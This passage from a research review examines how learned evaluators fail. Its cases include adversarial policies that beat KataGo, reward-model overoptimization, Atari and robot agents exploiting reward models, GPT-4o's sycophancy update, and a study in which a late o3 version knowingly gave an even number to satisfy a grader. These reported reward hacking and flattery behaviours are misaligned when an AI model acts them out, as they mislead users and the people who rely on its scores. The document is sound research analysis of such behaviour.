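Human players would agree that the scattered stones were dead and remove them, and KataGo would win easily. The researchers used a version of the Tromp-Taylor rules, which are common in computer Go. These rules leave such stones on the board, so KataGo got no points for the territory around them. Lan and colleagues objected that this is not how players normally decide a game, and that by realistic standards the attacker still loses.

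Wang and colleagues replied that these were the rules KataGo was set to use. It receives the rules as an input, it had trained under this version at least as often as under any other, and they had turned off the options that make it play more like a human. Its forecasts were also wrong under those rules. Over 250 games, KataGo's network estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5% after its last move, and on average it predicted a win by about 135 points. It won 1.2% of the games, and was one move away from losing by an average of 86 points.

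Even so, the objection affects what kind of error this was. The scattered stones were dead in the ordinary sense, so KataGo may have read the board correctly but predicted the result under the wrong scoring rule. The forecast would still be false, but improving the network's perception of the stones would not fix it.

The attacker won no games once KataGo searched with 32 or more simulations per move. This makes sense because two passes end the game, and when a search reaches a finished game, KataGo uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate. The researchers also wrote a patch that prevented KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the outcome. With the patch, the attacker lost all 1,000 test games. The patch introduced a minor weakness, because in some Go standoffs whoever moves first loses stones, and a player who can't pass may have to move first.

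### The cyclic attack

When Wang and colleagues trained an attacker against the patched KataGo, the attacker found a different method. It first plays a small group that looks dead, which KataGo surrounds with a closed ring of stones. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside while KataGo plays elsewhere. Finally, it fills the ring's last liberties and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

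For most of that time, KataGo could save the ring with a simple move, such as capturing the small group inside it. In one game the researchers analysed, KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker then spent more than 100 moves closing in. KataGo could still have escaped until move 189, and a person who had played for only a few months might have found the escape.

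The attack also worked on KataGo without the patch, and even when KataGo searched extensively. The attacker itself used 600 simulations per move.

| KataGo's simulations per move | Games | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo surpasses the best human players at about 128 simulations. Running ten million simulations takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

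KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of a game that it went on to lose, then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The high estimate was badly wrong for the game in progress, but it might be less unreasonable as a forecast of self-play, since a copy of KataGo in the attacker's place might never have tried to capture the ring.

The attacker beats KataGo, which beats every professional, but it is a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and on a public Go server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level, over more than 2,300 games. If it had beaten KataGo by playing better Go, it would have beaten the novice too.

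Other programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, although its search was still predicting KataGo's replies. The best human players almost never beat either program. One of the researchers, an expert player, learned the method by studying the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the top-ranked program on a Go server. The researcher also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other people have since beaten several more top programs in the same way.

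People can learn the method, so it can't depend on a precise arrangement of stones the way an altered image depends on precise pixel values. KataGo misevaluates a whole class of positions that people easily recognise. Its creator, David Wu, suspects that the network counts a ring's liberties more than once and so rates the group as very safe, which would make the error a misreading of the board.

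### Three attempts at a defence

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested three ways of defending KataGo against such attacks, training new attackers against each one. The last column of the table shows the computing used to train the attacker, including any earlier attacker it was built from, as a share of the computing used to train the defended program.

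| Defended program | New attack | Program's simulations per move | Attacker's wins | Share of computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
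| Hand-made positions, May 2024 | Cyclic, larger ring | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Cyclic, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

**Hand-made positions.** In December 2022, Wu began starting 0.08% of KataGo's practice games from positions with a cyclic attack under way. He had spent hours preparing contrasting examples, such as the same group with different numbers of liberties. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more variants. This worked against the original attacker, which won none of 400 games against a May 2023 network using search. But after Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, it won 47% of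 games against the same network at 4,096 simulations.

Wang and colleagues thought that much more training of this kind might eventually make KataGo impractical to exploit. Tseng and colleagues attacked later networks that had received over twice as much of it, and these were still vulnerable to cyclic attacks and to a new attack that doesn't use a ring. In this "gift" attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones and then needs to capture one back. The rules forbid the recapture because it would repeat an earlier position, so one of the attacker's dead groups comes back to life. KataGo had the relevant information, since one of its inputs marks the moves that this rule forbids. Giving up the stones would have gained KataGo nothing even if the rule hadn't applied.

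In February 2024, Wu added positions from both new attackers to KataGo's training. By May, the gift attacker's win rate at 512 simulations had fallen from 91% to zero, and the cyclic attacker's at 4,096 simulations had fallen from 65% to 3%. Tseng and colleagues then trained another attacker, which built a larger, more oblong ring and won 75% of its games at 4,096 simulations. Training it from an existing attacker took 293 GPU-days, compared with more than 41,000 for the KataGo network it defeated.

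The researchers next automated the contest. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the current attacker, then trained the attacker against the improved KataGo. Games against the attacker made up 18% of KataGo's training games, a far larger share than Wu had used. With modest search, the ninth-round KataGo beat every attacker it had trained against. It often lost to the attacker trained after it, and to a separate one that had not trained against any of the intermediate versions. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo somewhat, as the original won 66% of games against the final version when each used 4,096 simulations.

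All nine attackers exploited rings of stones, which differed in size, location and the shape of the group inside. To a person these are minor variations, and anyone who can defend against one can defend against them all. KataGo learned to handle each variant it practised on, but that learning didn't carry over well to the next variant. Finding new attacks took about 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

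The defence helped when the program searched more. The separate attacker won 81% of games at 512 simulations but only 4% at 4,096, and another new attacker's win rate fell from 91% to 5%. Tseng and colleagues caution against treating this as a lasting improvement, because an attacker's progress is hard to predict. The original cyclic attacker had made little progress for hundreds of processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that beat an opponent using heavy search.

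KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local rule for whether a group is safe that fails on large groups. The researchers therefore trained a Go program on a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. With 32,768 simulations, the program played at about the level of top professionals and won two of three games against professional players.

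The original attacker had never played the transformer but still won 2.5% of games against it at 512 simulations. A version with further training won 78% at 65,536. The high computing share in the table is partly an artefact, because it includes all the earlier training against KataGo and the transformer had received little training. The additional training took less computing than training the transformer had. The transformer also became more vulnerable to cyclic attacks as it got stronger, so the convolutional design can't be the whole explanation. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, in which a program faces only opponents that share its habits and may never have to learn how rings are captured.

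They propose a standard that a program could meet without playing perfectly. A program is "human-robust" if an observer who knew in advance where it would go wrong couldn't consistently get a much better result by letting an ordinary human player take over at those moments. None of the defended programs met the standard, because in every cyclic attack an amateur could have captured the group inside the ring.

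The newest KataGo network in these experiments dates from May 2024. The researchers did not test a larger type of KataGo network that appeared that same month. Their win rates therefore don't measure how vulnerable KataGo was in 2025 or 2026, though the earlier defences give little reason to assume that ordinary improvements removed the weakness.

### What more search repairs

Search is the most direct version of the correction test for a value network, since it gives the program more time to compute. The attacker's falling win rates suggest that search helps KataGo, but they don't prove that KataGo judges rings better when it searches more. The attacker's search modelled KataGo as if it didn't search, so its predictions got worse as KataGo searched more. A KataGo that searches deeply might also form fewer rings. Wang and colleagues compare this to someone who dislikes mushrooms and so is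 less likely to eat a poisonous one, whether or not they can recognise it.

A Go expert picked ten games that KataGo had lost and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. With 1,600 simulations, KataGo had chosen a losing move in all ten positions. More search corrected most of these mistakes. KataGo ranked a winning move first in five of the positions with 50,000 simulations and in eight with 500,000.

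These games came from an earlier version of the attacker. The researchers also took five positions from games in which the final version had beaten KataGo at 1 million simulations per move. They gave KataGo a billion simulations to find a winning move, but it chose a losing move in all five positions.

The formula that directs the search helps to explain why. At KataGo's turn in a position x, the search explores the move c with the highest value of

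V̄(c) + α·π(c)·√(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

V̄(c) is the average value of the positions examined so far after move c, π(c) is the probability the network assigns to c, S is the number of positions examined, and α is a constant. On the opponent's turn, the search subtracts the second term and picks the move with the lowest total, because a lower value for KataGo is better for the opponent.

Suppose KataGo's next move would leave the threat to its ring unanswered. The search can discover that this loses only by following the opponent's moves until the capture. But the network evaluates the ring as safe, so it probably gives those moves a low probability, and it still evaluates the positions before the capture as won. If all of the opponent's replies look equally harmless, V̄ is the same for each, and the formula divides the simulations roughly in proportion to π, so a reply with a probability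 of 1% gets about 1% of them. If the capture takes three such replies in a row, only about one simulation in a million reaches it.

Real searches are less regular than this, and they can speed up once they find the danger, because the average value of the capturing line falls and the search returns to it more often. But the same network chooses which lines to explore and scores the positions where they stop, so a mistake can steer the search away from the lines that would reveal it. Lan and colleagues saw this on a small scale in one of their altered positions, where KataGo still hadn't identified the winning move after 50 simulations because the network had given that move too low a probability.

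Wang and colleagues compared 25 games won by an earlier attacker against low-search opponents with 25 won by the final attacker against KataGo at 10 million simulations. On average, the capture came 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to save the game in the first set and 8.4 moves after it in the second. The attacker had apparently learned to set traps that take more moves to complete by training against opponents that searched more.

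To judge how well search repairs these errors, Tseng and colleagues measured, as a baseline, how quickly a program improves with more search against a copy of itself fixed at 512 simulations. Each defended program needed more search to beat the strongest attackers than to beat that copy, even though the attackers play like beginners.

Giving a network better information can fix errors that extra search corrects inefficiently. In a "ladder", one player chases a group diagonally across the board, and the outcome can depend on a stone dozens of moves away. Go programs used to misjudge ladders even with thousands of simulations. Wu solved this in KataGo by adding a conventional routine that works out ladders and gives the network the result as an input. Such a fix requires someone to already know about the weakness, and the gift attack shows that a network can receive the right information and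 still make mistakes.

The cyclic attack also limits what the correction test can tell us about other evaluators, because the mistake it causes survives a billion simulations and could easily pass for a settled preference. We know it is a mistake because the rules fix what counts as winning, and KataGo's own estimate collapses once the capture is a move away. When a reward model keeps giving a bad answer a high score after more computation, no approaching capture exposes the mistake, so the score's persistence is weak evidence that the model has the wrong values.

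## Experiments that train a system against a learned evaluator

The result of a Go game shows whether a forecast was wrong, but training a chatbot on a reward model provides no such check. The scores rise, but only new human ratings can show whether the answers have improved, and those are expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by using a large reward model in place of human raters and treating its scores as the truth. They optimised policies in the ordinary way, without trying to fool an evaluator as the researchers behind the gibberish and Go attacks had, and measured how the true score changed.

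### How the true score rises and falls

Gao and colleagues replaced the human raters with a reward model of 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, they labelled the answer that the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They used these labels to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting answers with the gold model.

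The true score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept climbing. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and its starting point. Measured from its starting level, the true score followed one formula for best-of-n,

d(α − βd)

and another for reinforcement learning,

d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Take the invented values α = 1 and β = 0.1. The first formula gives a true score of 1.6 at d = 2 and a peak of 2.5 at d = 5. At d = 10 the true score is back to zero, so the answers are no better than before any optimisation. The peak always comes at α/2β, so doubling β halves both the distance at which the true score peaks and the height of the peak.

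In the second formula the penalty grows more slowly, because log d grows more slowly than d. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the true score peaks at about 1.36 when d is about 2.7, and returns to zero when d is about 7.4. This formula can't be right very close to d = 0, where it implies an infinitely steep rise.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 samples, and it still held when they tested it with up to 60,000. Because n samples produce a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n, the test extended the range of d from about 2.4 to about 3.2. Reaching d = 5 would take about 200 billion samples per prompt.

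Larger proxies had a smaller β, so heavy optimisation against them did less damage. In reinforcement learning, α hardly changed with proxy size. Gao and colleagues suggest that the two constants reflect different errors. Independent normal noise makes the winning answer worse than its proxy score suggests, but it can't make the true score fall, so they link noise to the shortfall in α. They link β to extrapolation, as when a proxy keeps rewarding length far beyond the point where it helps. The curves fit this explanation but don't test it, because they show only how wrong the scores are.

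A starting policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion, because it was already better. The two had almost the same gap between proxy and true scores, and their true scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence. Gao and colleagues warned that the curves might not hold for models capable of deliberately manipulating an evaluator, which their models were not.

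The usual penalty on drift raised the proxy score at a given KL divergence but did not measurably improve the true score, so its effect resembled stopping the training early. This result may depend on the training settings.

### What later work changed

A separate reward model turned out not to be necessary for this rise and fall. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, studied methods that adjust a policy directly from rated pairs. These methods treat the policy itself as an evaluator. Its implicit score for an answer y is

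b·log(π(y) / π₀(y))

where π(y) is the probability that the policy writes the answer, π₀(y) is the probability before training, and b sets how strongly training resists drift. Training raises this score for preferred answers relative to rejected ones.

Rafailov and colleagues trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using three such methods and seven values of b. GPT-4 compared the summaries with human-written ones. As the permitted drift grew, quality generally rose and then fell, although the largest model showed little or no decline under one method. When the limit on drift was loose, most models performed best after training on only a quarter of the data.

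The reinforcement-learning formula fitted these results with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic in d, the form of Gao and colleagues' best-of-n formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula. The results therefore support the rise and fall more strongly than the exact equation. The later bound by Aouad and colleagues limits the gain according to the amount of preference data, which neither equation includes. GPT-4 was also the judge here, and other experiments have shown that AI judges can be fooled.

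Apart from the effect of model size, the implicit score's accuracy at ranking pairs had little or no relation to the quality of the policy's summaries. The smaller models also relied more on length, a simple feature that often goes with quality in this kind of data. These findings complicate the defence that the policy was good and only its evaluator was wrong. With direct training, the evaluator and the policy are the same network, so a mistaken generalisation about what people prefer is also a mistaken disposition to act.

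### Atari agents and badly timed rewards

An evaluator's mistakes are often hard to identify in language experiments. Video games make this easier because they have a built-in score. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) describes agents trained on nine games without access to that score. A reward model predicted a reward for each moment from the images on the screen. It learned from comparisons between pairs of clips, each about 1.7 seconds long. In most runs, a program compared the clips and chose the one that earned more points.

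The researchers normally collected new comparisons as the agent improved. In a separate test, they froze the finished reward model from a successful run and used it to train a new agent. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward climbed while the game score collapsed, even though starting with a finished reward model should have made learning easier. This happened because the agents had found loopholes in the reward model.

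Some of these loopholes came from badly timed rewards. The reward model was trained with the Bradley-Terry formula, which compared clips by their total predicted reward, so the timing of rewards within a clip didn't matter. If the game awards points at step 20 of a 25-step clip but the model predicts them at step 15, the total is still right, and the clip provides no evidence of the mistake. Predicted and real rewards can also agree well over long stretches of ordinary play. But an agent that keeps repeating whatever happens at step 15, without going on to step 20, could collect the predicted reward each time and never score a point.

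The model is wrong about when something happened, but calling this a misperception, in which it mistook the approach to a prize for the prize itself, may attribute too much to it. Its training did little to make it distinguish the two, so it may have no representation of the prize to misapply.

Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. If feedback continued, new comparisons could correct a loophole once the agent used it often, although the game score sometimes dropped in the meantime.

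Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning gives a rough idea of why retraining might help. Suppose developers split a total distance d into k equal stages and train a new reward model before each one. If α and β stay the same and the distances simply add up, the final true score is

k·(d/k)(α − β log(d/k)) = d(α − β log d + β log k)

Retraining therefore adds βd log k to the true score. In the earlier example, with α = 1 and β = 0.5, four stages would raise the true score at d = 2.7 from about 1.36 to about 3.24. Gao and colleagues derived this benefit but didn't test it, and they expect the formula to fail when the stages become very short.

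Retraining a reward model can't correct its errors if the annotators judge by the wrong standard. When Ibarz and colleagues used human annotators, the reward model failed to match the game score in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. In Montezuma's Revenge, annotators marked down clips in which the character died, although the game doesn't subtract points for dying, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout, they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the agent could sometimes gain by dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart.

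Labelling mistakes, at a rate of 5% to 10%, also hurt performance in Montezuma's Revenge. But a reward model that penalised deaths correctly reflected its annotators' preferences. Whether its scores were wrong depends on whether they were meant to track the game's points or the annotators' idea of good play.

### Numbers written into pictures

Some evaluators first describe an input in words and then score the description, so a person can read what passes between the two steps. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) built one to train an image generator. LLaVA, a vision-language model that answers questions about pictures, wrote a short description of each image. A second program then scored how close the description was in meaning to the original request. In the notation V(x) = v(f(x)), LLaVA is f and the comparison is v.

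The researchers prompted the generator for a given number of animals. It learned to write text loosely resembling the requested number instead of drawing that many animals. One image had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. LLaVA based its count on the writing, and the reward rose.

This is a clear case of misperception. It was reasonable to require that the description match the request, but LLaVA described the picture incorrectly. A person could confirm this by covering the text in the picture and asking LLaVA to describe it again. The error is easy to locate only because the designers separated describing the picture from scoring the description. An ordinary reward model might make the same mistake without producing a description that a person could read.

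Two other rewards in the same work show that odd images can result without any such mistake. One reward was the size of the image file after compression. The generator eventually produced meaningless noise, which is hard to compress. No network estimated the file size, so there was no misperception. The reward measured file size exactly, but nobody would want to maximise file size for its own sake.

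The other reward was a network trained on 176,000 human ratings of how attractive images were. Training against it turned realistic animals into artistic drawings. The highest-rated images in the network's training data were mostly artworks, so it seems to have learned its raters' taste fairly well. If a user wanted a photograph of a wolf, the mistake was using those ratings to get one.

Black and colleagues had no general remedy for overoptimisation. For each method, they inspected the images by hand and kept the last version of the generator before its output began to deteriorate.

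### Robots that satisfy their success detectors

A robot that learns from camera images needs some way to tell when it has finished a task. One common solution is to train a classifier to estimate p(success | s), the probability that an image s shows success, and use

r(s) = log p(success | s)

as the reward. Raising the estimate from 1% to 99% raises the reward from about −4.6 to about −0.01, whether or not the robot has done anything useful. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019) explains that a policy can learn to reach states unlike the classifier's training examples and set off a false success. How badly this goes depends on the examples of failure. To rule it out completely, they would have to cover every state that the robot could reach.

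*SERL* (2024) describes a remedy called VICE, which adds every state the policy visits to those examples as a failure and updates the classifier after each round of training. A false success then loses its reward soon after the policy begins to exploit it. The method needs no hand-picked failures, but it also labels real successes as failures once the robot starts to succeed. If a state is equally common among the examples of success and the states visited, the best-fitting classifier gives it a one-half probability of being a success. The reward therefore no longer depends only on whether the task is done. The method in the 2019 work instead queries a person about a modest number of states during training.

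Large vision-language models can now substitute for a classifier trained on each task, but they also make simple mistakes. *RoboReward* (2026) tested Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google DeepMind model designed for robotics. The model gave 5 out of 5 when a robot held a toy monkey above a towel without clearly putting it down, but only 2 when a robot opened a drawer successfully. In training, the first error reinforces an unfinished task and the second discourages a finished one.

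*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) examined how such errors affect training. An agent in a nut-assembly task received its rewards from a vision-language model, which often reported success before the task was complete. The agent learned to collect these false rewards, so its predicted reward rose throughout training, but it never completed the task.

Training against a learned evaluator sometimes fails only partially. *CriticHack* (2026) trained a simulated robot to open a drawer, using a learned visual reward called Robometer. All five training runs raised the robot's success rate, but they also increased the share of attempts in which it failed by acting on the wrong object. Five other runs, rewarded using the simulator's own record of task completion, raised success at least as much and left wrong-object failures unchanged. Because the task, layout and training method were the same,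 the learned reward must have caused the extra failures. Three runs with another learned reward, RoboReward-8B, showed the same pattern.

A developer who tracked only the success rate would have seen steady improvement. As with the diamonds and cut glass, a reward model might fail to detect which object the robot had moved, or it might detect this and still reward moving the wrong one. Either error would increase both outcomes.

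Human raters can be fooled in the same way. Gao and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, learned only to appear to grasp a ball. A reward model that gave this behavior a high score would have predicted the raters' judgments correctly, because the raters themselves misperceived what the hand was doing. Gao and colleagues' own experiment can't capture such errors because it treats the gold model as correct by definition.

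### Learned action values in offline reinforcement learning

Offline reinforcement learning trains an agent on a fixed set of recorded actions and results, with no chance to try anything new. The evaluator here is an action-value function Q(s, a), which estimates the total future reward if the agent takes action a in state s. A common training method adjusts Q towards

r + γQ(s′, a′)

where r is the reward received, s′ is the next state, a′ is the action that the current policy would take there, and γ is a number slightly below 1 that discounts later rewards.

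An error can enter through the next action, a′, because the data may contain no example of it. Suppose the network overrates an untried action by 5 points. If the policy now prefers that action and γ is 0.99, the target for the preceding action is 4.95 points too high, and the error passes back to earlier decisions. An agent acting in the world would try the overrated action, receive little reward and lower its estimate, but an offline agent never gets that correction. Training may therefore steer it towards whatever the network overrates most.

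Learning Q only from actions in the data avoids this feedback. Zhou, Peng and colleagues (2026) did this for a set of simulated manipulation tasks in *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning*. They separately trained a policy to imitate the recorded actions. This policy starts from random noise and refines it into an action over many small steps. At each step, they could also push the action in the direction that increased Q.

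Zhou and colleagues compared several ways of calculating the push toward higher Q-values. One calculated it at the unfinished, noisy action, although Q was trained only on finished actions. Over 20 tasks, this method produced the highest Q-values, higher even than choosing the best of many sampled actions, but it performed poorly and its actions were the furthest from the data. Their own method, which first estimates the finished action and calculates the push there, reached lower Q-values but did much better on the tasks.

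The unusually high Q-values suggest that the poor performance came from errors in Q that the search had found. The push from noisy actions could also have caused it, since in a simple one-dimensional example that push led to the wrong action even when Q was exactly right. But a push in the wrong direction would normally lower the final Q-value.

In most of the environments, pushing actions harder towards high Q-values improved the performance of Zhou and colleagues' method at first, but pushing too hard could move the actions outside the range of the data and reduce performance. Optimising harder had much the same effect in Gao and colleagues' experiments.

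The external standard here is the reward the agent actually receives, so an inflated Q-value is a false forecast, like KataGo's prediction that a doomed ring of stones is safe.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. The update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One was an extra reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

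OpenAI believes that, taken together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. A weighted sum shows how this could happen without any change in an individual score. Suppose a candid answer gets 2 points from the main signal and none from users, while a flattering answer gets 1 point from the main signal and 1.5 from users. If the user signal has a weight of 0.5, the candid answer wins by 2 to 1.75. If the weight is 1, the flattering answer wins by 2.5 to 2. (These numbers are invented, as OpenAI didn't publish the real weights.)

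The evidence suggests that the training correctly captured the approval users expressed with a thumbs-up, but that this approval was the wrong standard. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* similarly says that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback. Before the launch, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. If the training had rewarded answers that users didn't approve of, this test should have gone badly. However, the test measured the effect of the whole update, so it can't show how accurate the new signal was by itself.

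Some of the users may themselves have misperceived what they were rating. A person who is told that a poor business plan is brilliant, and believes it, gives a thumbs-up because of a false belief. Another person may know that the praise is empty and enjoy it anyway. Both ratings look the same in the data. Users also usually rate advice too soon for the rating to reflect what happens when someone acts on it.

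OpenAI had a better standard available in its published guidelines for model behaviour, which explicitly discourage sycophancy. Some of its expert testers had also said that the new model felt slightly off. But no evaluation before the launch tracked sycophancy, and OpenAI decided to trust the favourable numbers, which it later called the wrong decision. *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes a comment by Ryan Lowe, who used to work at OpenAI, calling it risky to include thumbs-up data at all because nobody understands all the ways it can go wrong.

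### What the trained policy ends up wanting

An evaluator's mistake can continue to affect models after the evaluator is no longer in use. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces why the company's models had begun to mention goblins and gremlins in their metaphors. After the launch of GPT-5.1, the word "goblin" became 175% more common in ChatGPT's answers. An optional personality called "Nerdy" produced 2.5% of all answers but 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin".

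OpenAI had used a reward signal to encourage this personality's playful style. In an audit, the signal tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than other answers to the same problem in 76.2% of the datasets. This comparison is close to a redescription test, though the answers may also have differed in other ways. A creature metaphor can be playful, so the signal may not have misread any of the answers. It seems to have scored one way of being playful too highly, which is closer to a misvaluation than a misperception.

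The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy. But as mentions of the creatures became more common in those answers, they increased by nearly the same proportion in answers without the instructions. OpenAI thinks that later stages of training reinforced the habit by reusing answers that the models had written. It retired the nerdy personality in March 2026 and removed the reward signal. By then GPT-5.5 had started training, and it mentioned the creatures even more often than its predecessor, although it never launched with the personality. OpenAI had to add an instruction to suppress the mentions in Codex, its coding tool.

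On David Papineau's theory of desire, one could say that such a model wants to mention goblins, since training favoured the habit for producing those mentions. The policy would then be making no mistake when it mentions them, because training turned the evaluator's mistake into one of the policy's own preferences. A more cautious description is that the policy has a verbal habit and no goal. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that the model would plan ahead or overcome an obstacle to mention a goblin.

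A policy could also learn a more general strategy of doing whatever it believes its evaluator rewards. During training, it may write the same answers as a policy that has learned something narrower. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, tried to tell the two apart by changing what a model believes about its grader (the system that scores its answers) and checking whether its behaviour changes accordingly.

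They worked with two copies of the same model. One copy trained on invented articles and papers in which graders reward a certain feature of code, such as a compact way of writing loops, while another authority wants the opposite. That authority might be the user, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional EU regulation. The other copy trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

grader gap = (how often the first copy uses the feature) − (how often the second copy uses it)

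If the copies use the feature 80% and 30% of the time, the gap is 50 percentage points. Setting the two authorities against each other matters because, if the documents mentioned only the grader, a model might adopt the feature on the assumption that users wanted it too, or simply from having read about it so often.

The researchers applied this measure to successive versions of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run aimed at capabilities, before any safety training. The gap tended to grow during reinforcement learning. Gaps between authorities that didn't include the grader stayed small. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed to finish its task. Whether the late version kept its promise depended heavily on whether it believed graders rewarded honesty or finishing the task. This belief had only a small effect on the early version.

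To check the measure, the researchers applied it to a model that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained to exploit faulty rewards. That model's gap on one coding feature was 86 points, against 33 for the original model. The gap changed much less in a second model that had learned the exploits less strongly.

A user asked a late version of o3 for a random odd number, but a stray block of text indicated that a grader would reward even numbers. The model reasoned that it should give an even number, and answered 4. It had understood the request and knew that 4 didn't meet it, so this wasn't a misperception. A model like this would knowingly exploit an evaluator that accidentally overrated even numbers, whereas the image generator that wrote numbers above its turtles didn't need to know how LLaVA would interpret them.

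The experiment doesn't show that the model values a grader's approval for its own sake, because Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include a model that pleases the grader only to protect another aim, for example by avoiding changes to itself. They also note that exploiting a reward doesn't require reward-seeking. A model can learn a narrow trick, such as skipping difficult software tests, without considering what scores its work.

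## Evidence from inside the networks about where the error enters

The localisation test requires examining the inside of the network, because scores alone don't show where a fault is. The best-described case is KataGo's failure to protect its rings of stones, which David Wu suspects comes from miscounting liberties.

### Counting liberties around a ring

In each layer of KataGo's convolutional network, information passes only between neighbouring points, so information about a distant stone takes many layers to arrive. In an online discussion in early 2023, Wu suggested that such a network would naturally learn to count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. For example, a stone with one liberty that receives a total of three from the east would pass four to the west.

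Suppose a chain of 20 stones has three liberties, each touching only one stone. A running total travels along the chain in each direction, increasing at each stone by the number of that stone's own liberties. Once the totals from both ends have reached a stone, adding them to the stone's own liberties gives three. Further rounds don't change this count, because there are no liberties beyond the ends to add.

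If the chain instead forms a closed ring, such as the outline of a 6-by-6 square, again with three liberties, a total that travels round it returns to its starting point and keeps growing. After 20 rounds, a stone with no liberties of its own has received three from each direction, so its count is six. After 40 rounds its count is 12. If the attacker's surrounding stones have five liberties, the ring will run out first and die, but a network that has reached a count of 12 will evaluate it as safe.

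To count correctly, the network would have to keep track of which stones a total had already passed through. Wu expects this to be harder to learn and to use more of the network's capacity. The network handles small rings correctly because they are common and a few layers can take in the whole shape. Wu estimates that large rings that aren't already safe for another reason probably occur in fewer than 0.1% of games, so ordinary training rarely penalises the simpler method.

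Wu was more than 70% confident that convolution and the shortage of examples were the main causes, though some details of the account might be wrong. If this account is right, f passes v a wrong liberty count, and v correctly treats a group with 12 liberties as safe.

Wu's main evidence came from editing boards. When Wu broke the ring but kept the group inside it surrounded, the misjudgement went away. It made no difference whether most of the ring's liberties lay outside it or between it and the inner group. Wu found that Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo also misjudged rings.

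These edits show that the closed ring triggers the error, but they don't show that the network double-counts liberties. It might count them correctly and still overestimate the safety of closed rings, and breaking the ring would correct that error too. Distinguishing the two explanations would require finding the liberty count inside the network and reading it.

The effect of retraining is ambiguous in a similar way. About two months after adding ring positions to KataGo's training, Wu reported that the network's move choices and value estimates had changed dramatically for many such positions. This supports the idea that examples had been too rare, but more examples would help with almost any mistake about rings. If retraining had replaced a faulty counter with a correct one, the repair should have carried over to new rings. Instead, Tseng and colleagues beat the retrained program with a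 larger ring. Wu later attributed such failures to the huge number of ways fights around rings can vary.

The vision transformer is a bigger problem for Wu's account. According to the researchers' website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, they trained it because all the programs known to be vulnerable, including Sai, Golaxy and FineArt, used convolutional networks. A transformer doesn't need to relay totals from stone to stone, yet the cyclic attack beat it too. It might still have learned a flawed running count, and Wu had said beforehand that a transformer might or might not be vulnerable. But the result removes much of the reason to expect this particular mistake. The shortage of rings in self-play is now the better-supported half of the explanation.

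### Channels that respond to a ring

Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on pairs of boards that differed by only one or two stones, so that a ring was closed on one board and broken on the other. The liberties, the fate of every group and the best moves were the same on both boards, and the score differed by at most one point. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two boards very differently.

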